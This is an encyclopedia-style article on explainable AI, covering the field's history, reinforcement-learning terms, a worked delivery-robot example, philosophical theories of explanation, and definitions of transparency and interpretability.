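# Explainable AI: what counts as an explanation of a decision-making agent

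## Classifiers, agents and the questions people ask about them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The result is typically a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. An engineer can inspect every number and still not know why the network turned down a loan or steered a robot to the left. XAI researchers build methods for answering such questions, but they disagree about what counts as an answer. Philosophers were arguing about what makes something an explanation long before XAI existed.

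### Where the field came from

The problem is older than today's neural networks. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections by applying if-then rules collected from physicians. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how a doctor could reply to any of its questions by typing WHY. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, WHY displayed the rule it was applying, which was that certain laboratory findings, in an infection caught outside hospital, pointed to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displayed the larger goal of identifying the organism, and HOW showed where an established fact had come from. MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal and rule it had tried, and because its rules were uniform enough for a simple routine to turn them into English.

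MYCIN's answers still covered a narrow range, as Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students with its rules (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). WHY had a single meaning, roughly "how is this information useful?". One rule forbade tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN did not store that reason, so it could not tell a student why the rule was justified.

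The term "explainable artificial intelligence" was in use by 2004, when *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso) applied it to software that explained the actions of simulated troops. It became common through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning's August 2016 briefing for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed what users want to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?", when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. DARPA's explainable AI programme started in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) defines explainable AI as AI that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future.

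DARPA set two kinds of test problem. In one, a system flags items of interest in large amounts of video and images, and an analyst decides which to pursue. In the other, a system learns to fly simulated drone missions, and an operator reviews a mission afterwards and decides which tasks to give it next time. Of the 11 teams that built systems, five worked only on the first problem, three only on the second and three on both.

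Agents were part of the programme from the beginning, but most of the field's methods were developed to explain single predictions. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that most work in explainable machine learning concerns supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. Such predictions are convenient to explain because each has one input and one output, so "which parts of the input influenced the output?" is a well-defined question. Researchers who turned to agents often kept that question, treating the agent's situation as the input and its action as the label.

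### Classifiers and agents

A classifier is a learned function *y = f(x)* that takes one input *x*, such as a photograph, and gives one output *y*, such as the label "cat". *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) counts any system as a classifier if people judge it on single predictions, however many rounds of internal computation each prediction takes. The classifier's answer about one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

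An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, and each action affects what it encounters next. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive numerical scores for them. The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical object written *(S, A, T, R, γ)*. *S* is the set of possible states, which are the situations the agent can be in at a given moment, and *A* is the set of actions. The transition function *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function *R* gives the score for that step. The discount factor *γ*, a number above 0 and up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent does not know *T* and *R* in advance and has to learn from experience. Often it also sees only part of the state, called an observation.

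A policy, written *π*, is the agent's rule for acting. It may name one action for each state, *π(s) = a*, or give a probability for each action, *π(a|s)*. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from a given moment *t* on:

*G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …*

The Q-value *Q(s, a)* is the return that the agent can expect, averaged over chance, if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with good estimates of its Q-values can act simply by picking the action with the highest one. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent corrects an estimate after each step:

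*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))*

Here *s′* is the state the agent has just reached, the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there, and the learning rate *α* sets how much one experience can change the estimate.

A trajectory records one run of an agent as *τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)*, where *s*, *a* and *o* are states, actions and observations. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute success and failure to the whole trajectory rather than to any one decision. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that traditional methods assume a single pass from input to output, whereas an agent's outputs become its later inputs.

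### A robot and two corridors

A constructed example, with invented numbers, puts these terms to work. A delivery robot stands at a junction from which two corridors lead to its destination. Every step costs it 1 point. The short corridor takes 4 steps, but it is crowded, and the robot has a 30% chance of a collision that costs 20 points. The long corridor takes 8 steps and carries no risk. Without discounting (*γ* = 1), the Q-values at the junction are:

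*Q(short) = 4 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−20) = −10*

*Q(long) = 8 × (−1) = −8*

The robot takes the long corridor, which is better by 2 points on average but not on every trip. On seven trips in ten, the robot would have passed through the short corridor smoothly and lost only 4 points.

Suppose a neural network has learned by Q-learning to estimate these two values from the camera image, with each trip counted as one action and *α* set to 0.1. If its estimate for the short corridor is −10, a smooth trip (−4) raises the estimate by 0.6 and a trip with a collision (−24) lowers it by 1.4. Seven smooth trips and three trips with collisions cancel out, so the estimate stays close to −10, which is the correct value.

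However, the network learned to respond only to floor colour. In the buildings where the robot trained, crowded short corridors always had red floors and empty ones always had grey floors, so colour was enough to predict crowds. The robot is then put to work in a building where the short corridor has a red floor but is empty. The camera image shows that nobody is there, but the network's estimate for the short corridor stays at −10. The robot therefore takes the long route and scores −8, when the short route would have scored −4. The log of its moves and rewards looks exactly like the log of a sensible detour around a crowd.

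### Local and global, intrinsic and post-hoc

XAI researchers usually classify explanations in two ways, which Puiutta and Veith (2020) carried over from classifiers to agents in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. One is by scope, which can be local or global. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as "The robot took the long corridor this morning because the short one had a red floor." A global explanation covers the system's general behaviour, such as "The robot takes the long corridor whenever the short one has a red floor, and otherwise takes the short one."

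The other distinction is when the explanation becomes available. A system is intrinsically explainable if people can read its decisions off its own structure, as they could if the robot ran on a small decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no tests. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a system that nobody can read directly. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed to an action, as a local example. Its global example is a surrogate, here a decision tree trained to imitate the opaque policy.

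Milani and colleagues warn that a surrogate is an approximation and that it learns only from situations in the sample runs. For example, an engineer who trained a tree on the robot's runs in the old buildings might get one that tests for people instead of red floors. The tree would match the network's choices in all those runs but misrepresent what the network responds to.

The two distinctions are still commonly used for agents, for instance in *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that pursue several objectives at once. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a scheme made for classifiers inappropriate for agents because it leaves out reward and policy, which classifiers do not have. That seems too strong, because the distinctions hold for agents too. But they do leave a gap, since the global rule about red floors predicts every turn the robot will make and yet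 contains nothing about steps, collisions or the penalty for either.

### What the existing methods explain

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and classifies methods first by what they explain, then by how. A method may explain a policy, a sequence of interactions between agent and environment, or a single action. The distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods falls under "how". The survey's paper counts are very uneven, and some papers are counted more than once.

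| What the method explains | Works | Main ways of explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 176 | A policy in readable form, whether learned that way or copied from an opaque one (88); a readable account of states, rewards or transitions (49); summaries of behaviour (29); visual tools (10) |
| Sequence | 13 | Comparison with an alternative sequence (6); the moments that mattered most (4); a readable account of states, actions or transitions (3) |
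| Action | 90 | Features of the state that drove the choice (54); outcomes to expect from the action (31) |

Unlike classifiers, agents make sequences of decisions, but these sequences have had by far the least attention. Saulières attributes this to the influence of classifier research, where a method explains either one decision or the whole model, with nothing in between. This is an assumption he does not test, though it fits the history. The figure of 13 predates most of the work on agents built from language models, which leave long written records of their steps.

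The shortage has practical consequences. If a robot makes twenty turns on a delivery and arrives late, its owner wants to know which turn caused the delay. Neither twenty separate local explanations nor a summary of the policy identifies that turn. It is also not well established how much existing methods help their intended users. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, only 55 include a user study of their method.

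### What "why" can ask

Someone watches the robot turn into the long corridor and asks why it went that way. The question can mean at least five things, each with its own answer.

1. What in the input triggered the action? The red floor of the short corridor.
2. What was the action expected to achieve? A trip of 8 steps without a collision, for a return of −8, against an estimated −10 for the short corridor.
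3. What was the robot after? A delivery at the lowest cost in points, which under this reward means few steps and no collisions. One can doubt whether a network that reacts only to floor colour is after anything at all.
4. Was the choice right? With a crowd in the short corridor it was, by 2 points on average. With the corridor empty it was wrong by 4.
5. How did training produce it? Red floors and crowds always came together, so the network never had to tell them apart.

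Saulières's three targets do not identify which reading someone has in mind, since all five can concern the same action. Milani and colleagues come closer by grouping methods according to whether they point to the immediate input, to the experiences and rewards that shaped the agent, or to its long-term behaviour. This puts the first and fifth readings in separate groups. Neither survey has a group for whether the choice was right, the same gap that Clancey's students ran into with the tetracycline rule.

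Some replies are true but answer none of the five. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) note that there is often no clear guidance on what makes a good explanation of a sequential decision, and offer "the action had the highest Q value given this state" as one candidate. That is true of every move by an agent that always picks the highest Q-value, so it cannot help anyone understand a particular move. Other replies answer one reading correctly and mislead about the rest. In the empty corridor, "it expected a lower cost that way" accurately reports the network's estimates, but a person who hears it will probably assume that the robot had noticed somebody in the way.

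## What makes an answer an explanation

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans, and they have long disagreed about what must connect the two. Their theories mostly concern why something happened. Explaining what a word means and defending a decision as the right one are different tasks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that the best-known theories were never meant to cover them. The delivery robot gives us a simple event to test the theories on. In the new building, the robot reaches the junction and turns into the long corridor, although the short corridor, which has a red floor, is empty.

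### Deriving the event from laws

Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") treats an explanation as an argument. He and Paul Oppenheim set out the conditions in 1948. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, the explanans must be true, and it must contain at least one law of nature without which the derivation would fail. Such an argument shows that the event was to be expected. For the robot it runs:

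1. Whenever the short corridor has a red floor, the robot takes the long one.
2. The short corridor has a red floor.
3. Therefore the robot takes the long one.

This passes only if line 1 is a law. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure", which is a law, with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which is true only by accident, if at all. He never found a definition that separates the two kinds of statement. Line 1 covers a single machine, so few people would call it a law of nature, but it does hold in the new building. The rival generalisation, that the robot takes the long corridor only when the short one is crowded, was true of every training run but fails in the new building.

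Some arguments meet all of Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. With the laws of light, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, and also the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, the robot takes the long corridor only where the floor is red, so an observer can deduce the floor's colour from the robot's turn, but the turn does not explain why the floor is red. The philosopher Wesley Salmon added the case of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. It is true, and perhaps even a law, that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't.

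Hempel's conditions may also be too strict. Michael Scriven pointed out that "my knee hit the desk and that knocked over the inkwell" explains the spill without citing any law. Hempel replied that such a statement tacitly claims that a law exists.

Many laws give only probabilities, so Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, distinguished two further types of explanation. A deductive-statistical explanation derives one probability from more general ones. If the robot has a 30% chance of a collision on each trip through a crowd, and the trips are independent, the chance of three collisions in three trips is 2.7%. An inductive-statistical explanation accounts for a single event by showing that it was highly probable. It can explain a trip without a collision, which has a probability of 70%, but not a collision, which has a probability of 30%.

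Salmon's statistical relevance model, from 1971, dropped the requirement that an explanation make the outcome highly probable. An explanation then gives the overall probability of the outcome, divides the cases into groups by every factor that changes that probability, and names the group the case belongs to. Suppose that half of the short corridors the robot enters are crowded and that it never collides in an empty one. The chance of a collision is 15% overall, 30% in crowded corridors and zero in empty ones. On Salmon's model, these figures explain a collision in a crowded corridor and a smooth trip there equally well, which Salmon accepted. A more serious problem is that statistics often fail to identify causes. Red floors and crowds always occurred together in the robot's old buildings, so statistics from those runs can't show which of them the robot responds to when it takes the long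 corridor.

### Causal processes and mechanisms

By 1984 Salmon had given up on purely statistical accounts. In his causal-mechanical model, we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it and those that make it up. A causal process can carry a mark, as a scuffed baseball carries its scuff. A shadow is not a causal process, because a distortion in it disappears as the shadow moves on. A causal interaction is a meeting of two processes that changes both.

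In the robot's case, light bounces off the floor into the camera, the camera sends signals through the processor, and the processor's output drives the wheels. This is all true, but light from the walls and the ceiling takes the same route. Christopher Hitchcock made this objection to Salmon's model in 1995, using billiard balls as his example. The cue leaves chalk on a ball, which then carries both the chalk and its momentum, but only the momentum affects where the balls go. Salmon's model cannot single out the momentum, or the red floor. Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and proposed combining causal processes with statistical relevance. That would not help with the robot's training runs, in which light from the floor and light from the people both reached the camera and coincided with the same turn.

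Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed a mechanistic account of explanation in 2000, mainly with biology in mind. On this account, explaining a phenomenon means identifying the entities and activities that regularly produce it, from the starting conditions to the end state, without gaps. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give the example of protein synthesis, where the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA and the activities include their binding to each other. A mechanistic explanation of the robot's turn would show which units of the network react to red and how their signals lower the estimate for the short corridor to −10. Showing only that the robot takes the long corridor when the floor is red would not be enough, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works without showing how.

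The main dispute about mechanisms is how much detail an explanation needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Craver regards the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a mere "mechanism sketch". The model gives a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but leaves out the molecular machinery that opens them. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens would remove every premise that is not needed to derive the event from its causes. In the robot's case, this would remove the exact shade of red and the texture of the walls. Erasmus and colleagues would stop at the level of the network and leave out the circuits, unless something about the decision depended on them.

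### What would have changed the outcome

James Woodward's interventionist account, from 2003, starts from experiments. *C* causes *E* if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E* or its probability. An intervention is a change to *C* that can affect *E* only by way of *C*, as in a well-run randomised trial. A causal explanation then needs three things:

1. a true causal generalisation, *E = f(C)*
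2. the actual value of *C*, from which the actual value of *E* follows
3. information, from the same generalisation, about how *E* would have differed if *C* had been different.

Suppose an engineer lays a grey mat over the red floor and changes nothing else. The network's estimate for the short corridor rises to −4, the value it learned for grey floors, and the robot takes the short route. If she instead leaves the floor red and sends ten people into the corridor, the estimate and the route stay the same. The red floor, not a crowd, therefore explains the turn, even in the old buildings, where the crowd was really there. No amount of data from those buildings could have shown this without an experiment like the one with the mat.

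Woodward does not require laws, only a generalisation that is invariant, meaning it still holds under some range of interventions. Hooke's law, for example, holds until the spring breaks. An explanation is deeper the more questions it answers about what would have happened otherwise, and the robot's training explains its turn more deeply than the colour of the floor does. If the designers had trained the robot with a collision penalty of *c* points, its estimate for a crowded short corridor would have settled near *−4 − 0.3c*, against −8 for the long one. The robot therefore learns to avoid red floors only if *c* is greater than about 13.3. With a penalty of 10, the estimate would have been −7, and the robot would have gone straight through. Lengthening the long corridor to 12 steps after training would not affect the turn, because the network responds only to floor colour.

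Critics have asked what counts as a "possible" intervention and what makes claims about hypothetical cases true. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake also object that the most detailed description always answers the most questions, so a list of every number in the network would be a better explanation than "the floor was red". Woodward described one response in 2021, which is that a coarse variable can make finer ones irrelevant. For example, once the colour of the floor is fixed, individual pixel values make no further difference to the robot's turn.

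### Questions and their contexts

All these accounts treat explanation as a relation between explanans and explanandum that does not depend on who is asking. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that no such relation exists. On his pragmatic account, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, which has three parts: a topic, or the fact asked about; a contrast class, or the alternatives that did not happen; and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of answer is wanted. The context supplies the last two. A good answer is true, favours the topic over the alternatives, and does so better than rival answers. Someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may want to know why this one is warped and that one is not, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. They may also want either a cause or a function.

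The five readings of "why did the robot go that way?" correspond to five relevance relations. The red floor and the penalty used in training can therefore both be correct answers, to different questions. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on what a relevance relation can be. One could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of someone's death by the position of the planets. If a defender replies that current science rules out astral influence, then an explanation is whatever current science accepts as one. This is little help where experts agree on the facts but disagree about whether they explain anything. XAI researchers are often in that position, since they can inspect every number in a network and still dispute whether a highlighted image explains its output.

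### What the hearer already knows

Context also matters in the formal definition that the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed. They describe the world with variables and equations. Factors outside the model set some of the variables, and the equations determine the rest. A context is one setting of the outside factors, and *K* is the set of contexts that the hearer considers possible. Relative to *K*, the fact *X = x* explains an event *φ* if it meets four conditions:

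- EX1: *φ* is true in every context in *K*, so the hearer already accepts that it happened.
- EX2: in every context in *K* where *X = x* is true, it is a sufficient cause of *φ*. Roughly, with some other variables perhaps held at chosen values, changing *X* would prevent *φ* and restoring it would bring *φ* back.
- EX3: no smaller part of *X = x* meets EX2.
- EX4: *X = x* is false in at least one context in *K* and true in at least one other, so it would be news to the hearer but not impossible.

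Suppose the robot takes the long corridor if the floor is red (*F = 1*) or if an operator overrides it by remote control (*O = 1*). A supervisor in another building knows this rule and hears that the robot took the long corridor. For all she knows, there was only a red floor, only an override, or both. "The floor was red" meets all four conditions. "The corridor was crowded" fails EX2, because crowds do not appear in the rule. If the robot had no remote control, the supervisor could work out from its route that the floor was red. "The floor was red" would then fail EX4, because she would already know it.

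A visitor who can see the red floor but does not know that it matters needs to be told that this robot responds to floor colour. Halpern and Pearl count this as an explanation because they allow an explanation to include part of the causal model. They borrow an example from Peter Gärdenfors about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) adopted the definition for learning agents and concluded that an explanation for one person may not be an explanation for another.

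The definition also allows partial explanations, which can be better or worse. For example, "she went to the Canary Islands" only partially explains why Victoria is tanned, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have used a tanning salon. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given that she went and came back tanned, Halpern and Pearl give the explanation a goodness of 0.9.

The definition does not require an explanation to be true. "The operator overrode the robot" also meets all four conditions, even if no operator was on duty, though Halpern and Pearl note that the requirement is easy to add. A harder problem is that whether something counts as an explanation depends on which variables the model contains. Turning an unnamed background factor into a named variable can create an explanation where there was none, which Halpern and Pearl compare to introducing gods to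 account for inexplicable events. For example, a manufacturer could add a variable called "caution" to its model of the robot and then use it to explain every detour.

### How people explain things to one another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) examines what people ask for and accept as explanations, rather than what an explanation ought to be. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications and discussed a selection chosen for being current and relevant. In one of the experiments he discussed, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two colliding balls and tracked their eyes while they judged what would have happened without the collision. The participants' gaze followed the path that one of the balls would have taken.

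Much of the evidence concerns physical events and human behaviour. Miller applies it to AI partly by relying on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people ascribe human traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them as from people. Lim and Dey found some direct evidence in user studies of applications that adapt to their surroundings, where people often asked "Why not …?".

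Miller's first finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they do not mention the other. Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish four forms of question, which for the robot would be:

- Plain fact: why did the robot take the long corridor?
- Contrast between properties: why did it take the long corridor rather than the short one?
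- Contrast between objects: why did this robot take the long corridor while that one took the short one?
- Contrast over time: why did it take the long corridor today when it took the short one yesterday?

Which answers are useful depends on the foil. "It had a delivery to make" explains why the robot moved rather than stood still, but not why it chose the long corridor over the short one, since both lead to the destination. According to Lipton, a contrastive answer has to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. This is often easier than giving a full explanation, because the explainer can leave out all the causes that the fact and the foil share. But the explainer has to know the foil or guess it. Treating the foil as simply "not the long corridor" does not help, because the explainer would then have to give all the causes again.

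Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every why-question has a foil. They think that plain-fact questions, often asked out of curiosity, call for an unbroken causal chain instead. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, mention the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could handle this if they were. He seems right about the second point, since Hempel could take "the long corridor rather than the short one" as the fact to be explained. Contrast adds guidance about which of many true statements to give.

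People also select which causes to mention. They typically cite one or two, and what they find abnormal influences which ones. The robot's turn depended on a charged battery, working motors and a delivery order, but someone asking why it turned usually doesn't want to hear about those. Explanations are also social, because explainers fit them to what they think the hearer believes, much as EX4 requires. Miller therefore denies that extracting and displaying a causal chain is enough to explain something.

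His remaining finding is that citing causes usually works better than citing probabilities. "Robots of this type take the long corridor in most buildings" leaves the hearer wondering why. Miller puts this cautiously ("probabilities probably don't matter") and adds that truth and likelihood remain important. Probabilities may also affect which cause people select. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Lien and Cheng (2000) in which people preferred to describe a cause at the level that maximised

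*Δp = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)*

For the robot, "a red floor" has a *Δp* of 1, while "a crimson floor" has a lower *Δp* because the robot also avoids other reds.

These findings concern what satisfies people, and a satisfying answer can be false. "Somebody was in the way" is contrastive, brief, causal and easy to understand, but it is wrong in the case of the empty corridor. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be preferable when the aim is to build trust. Anyone who wants to know what the robot responded to should still prefer the more likely one. Miller's findings are best used to choose among true explanations.

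### Are neural networks already explainable?

Erasmus and colleagues think that the XAI literature has confused explaining with making people understand. They argue that neural networks are explainable already, in the same sense as any other phenomenon that scientists study. Their argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. Something is an explanation if its explanans stands in the right relation to its explanandum. The relation may be deduction from laws, inference from statistical laws, the tracing of causes or the depiction of a mechanism.
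2. Making the explanans more complex does not destroy that relation.
3. So added complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable.
4. The outputs of neural networks have explanations of these four kinds.
5. So neural networks are explainable, however large they are.
6. Understanding depends on the person as well as the explanation, and complexity can defeat it.
7. So if greater accuracy costs anything, it costs understanding, and not explainability.

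Step 2 is easiest to see for deduction. If an event follows from a law, it also follows from ten laws that together imply that law. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Step 2 is less secure for statistical explanations. Suppose the robot had a 70% chance of getting through a crowd smoothly, and it did. We then learn that the crowd was a school class, which lowers the probability to 40%. By Hempel's standard, the smooth trip is no longer explained. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the same process can still explain the event, though the explanation has become less successful. But when they introduce Hempel's model, they say that facts that make an event improbable cannot explain it.

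Their example for step 4 is an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in a clinic it agreed with expert ratings 90% of the time. The network's rating of an image follows by arithmetic from its weights (the adjustable numbers), the image's pixel values, and the rule that the image goes into the most probable category. The same can be done for the robot, where the calculation gives −10 for the short corridor and −8 for the long one. It is doubtful that the weights of a single network amount to anything like a law, but the causal and mechanistic versions do not need laws, and the argument needs only one version to succeed.

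One objection is that such a list explains nothing because nobody can grasp it. Philosophers with a pragmatic view hold that an explanation has to suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues answer that one can choose among the traditional models to suit the purpose without making the audience part of the definition, and that pragmatists accept the same basic structure of explanans and explanandum and merely build on it. Their main reply is that a person can have an explanation without understanding it, as students often do when they repeat explanations. Most recent theories hold that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but that does not imply the reverse.

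This reply shows that the objection does not follow from those theories of understanding, but the objection could still be true, since a pragmatist can consistently hold that explanation and understanding each require the other. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "explanation". However the word is used, an engineer who has the full list of weights can calculate what the robot would do at a grey floor only by running the network, which she could do before she had the list. The list does not show her that colour is what matters. Erasmus and colleagues accept that people who call for explainable AI want something they can understand, and they propose that researchers provide it through "interpretation", which turns one explanation into a more understandable one.

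### Explanations and approximate models

Making an explanation understandable usually means leaving things out. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that a complete specification of a model and its training data might count as a complete explanation but would be incomprehensible, while any explanation a person can follow is only approximately correct. Explanations are almost never unique, so a developer has to choose among many approximations.

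Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this makes most XAI output more like a scientific model than an everyday explanation. Newtonian physics, for example, is a model that engineers use daily, even though it breaks down at very large and very small scales. As the statistician George Box put it, "All models are wrong, but some are useful." A model is useful to people who know where it works, but it can mislead everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that XAI researchers seldom test their approximations or state the range over which those approximations hold.

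The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished between the properties that a model is known to share with its target, those known to differ, and those not yet known to do either. A decision tree that imitates a robot, but tests for people where the robot tests for red floors, illustrates all three. The tree's choices are known to match the robot's in the old buildings, where crowds and red floors occur together. Nobody knows whether the robot also tests for people until someone tries it in a building where crowds and red floors don't occur together. The trial shows that the robot doesn't test for people, which makes this a known difference.

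One alternative to explaining a system through an approximate model is to give people contrastive explanations, chosen for relevance and open to discussion. A loan applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income. One can compute such a statement exactly from the original system, and researchers have tried to do the same for agents. However, the statement covers only one alternative case, which may not be the one the applicant cares about.

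The contrast between models and explanations is less sharp than Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest. They say a good approximation answers what-if questions within its range, which is close to what Woodward asks of an explanation. Woodward also expects most generalisations to fail somewhere, so a limited range does not disqualify an explanation. An explanation is dangerous when nobody has stated its range, as with the tree that tests for people.

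### Explaining a sequence of actions

The robot's delivery took twenty turns and arrived late, and the owner wants to know why the whole trip went as it did. Krajna and colleagues name three things that make agents harder to explain than classifiers: each situation depends on earlier actions, rewards arrive late, and it is hard to tell which actions earned them.

For Hempel, a deductive explanation of the whole trip would need laws about the building as well as the robot. This limits the argument of Erasmus and colleagues. The weights and a recorded camera image are enough to derive each turn separately, but not what the robot saw next, which depended on doors, lifts and people for which nobody has a complete set of equations. A statistical explanation can fail even if every turn was highly probable. If each of the twenty turns had a probability of 90%, given the ones before it, the whole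 sequence had a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, far below the high probability Hempel requires. Salmon's statistical relevance model has no such threshold, but it requires dividing all possible histories into groups, and twenty choices between two corridors already allow more than a million sequences.

Causal and mechanistic explanations have to include events outside the robot, because the end state of one decision becomes part of the starting condition for the next through the robot's interaction with the building. Erasmus and colleagues point out that a network with internal loops can always be unrolled into a chain of steps. One can unroll the robot's trip too, but the chain has to include what happened in the corridors between decisions.

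On Woodward's account, the owner needs to know how the arrival time would have changed if the robot had turned differently at some point. "If it had turned left at the third junction" can mean either that the later turns stay the same or that the robot keeps choosing by its policy from its new position. Q-values assume the second. The arrival times can differ between the two, because a wrong turn that adds two minutes may also lead the robot to a lift it would otherwise have missed. Because the building is unpredictable, an engineer would have to compare many reruns.

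Halpern and Pearl's definition can cover a sequence if each variable is labelled with its step. To use it, the owner must also state exactly what needs explaining. In one of their examples, heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and lightning sets the forest alight in June. The rain was a cause of the fire happening in June, but not of there being a fire at all. Similarly, a detour early in the trip may explain why the robot got stuck in a crowd at noon rather than at 11:50, but if the crowd was there at both times, the detour does not explain why the robot got stuck at all.

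For van Fraassen and Miller, the foil is now another whole trip, and each possible route gives a different foil. Lipton advised comparing a fact with a foil that has largely the same history, so that the difference stands out. For the late delivery, that suggests comparing the actual trip with one that was identical up to a single turn. The owner will accept one or two turns as the explanation, and which ones depends on whether she expected the robot to be faster, take a different route or wait for the crowd to clear.

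## Transparency and interpretability

Someone can have the full list of a network's weights without understanding its decisions. XAI researchers use the words "transparency" and "interpretability" to mark this difference, but they disagree about which word means what. In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) collected published definitions of these two terms and of "explainability" and "understandability". For each of the four, they found at least one definition that equated the term with how well people can understand the system.

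### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts transparency with post-hoc explanation, which may give useful information about a model without showing how it works. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability concerns the entire model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
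- Decomposability concerns the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with ten thousand named inputs is decomposable, but nobody could work through it by hand. Lipton therefore argues that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Simulatability is also ambiguous. A tree with a thousand nodes may need only ten tests to reach a prediction, so a person can follow each prediction but not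 take in the whole tree.

Decomposability can mislead someone who reads one part of a model on its own. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three terms but gives algorithmic transparency a different meaning. It applies the term to models whose mathematical steps from input to output can all be inspected. The robot's network meets this definition, since anyone with the weights can follow the arithmetic, but it doesn't meet Lipton's, because nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

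### What "interpretable" means

Miller adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and uses "explainability" to mean the same thing. Interpretability in this sense depends on the observer. The understanding can come from a post-hoc explanation or from a design that makes decisions easier to follow.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "interpretable" to describe a model whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the domain. For example, its designers may require its output to rise whenever a certain input rises. Rudin contrasts this with building a second model to explain a black box, which is a model that is a trade secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. A good explanation makes a black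 box more interpretable by Biran and Cotton's definition, but not by Rudin's.

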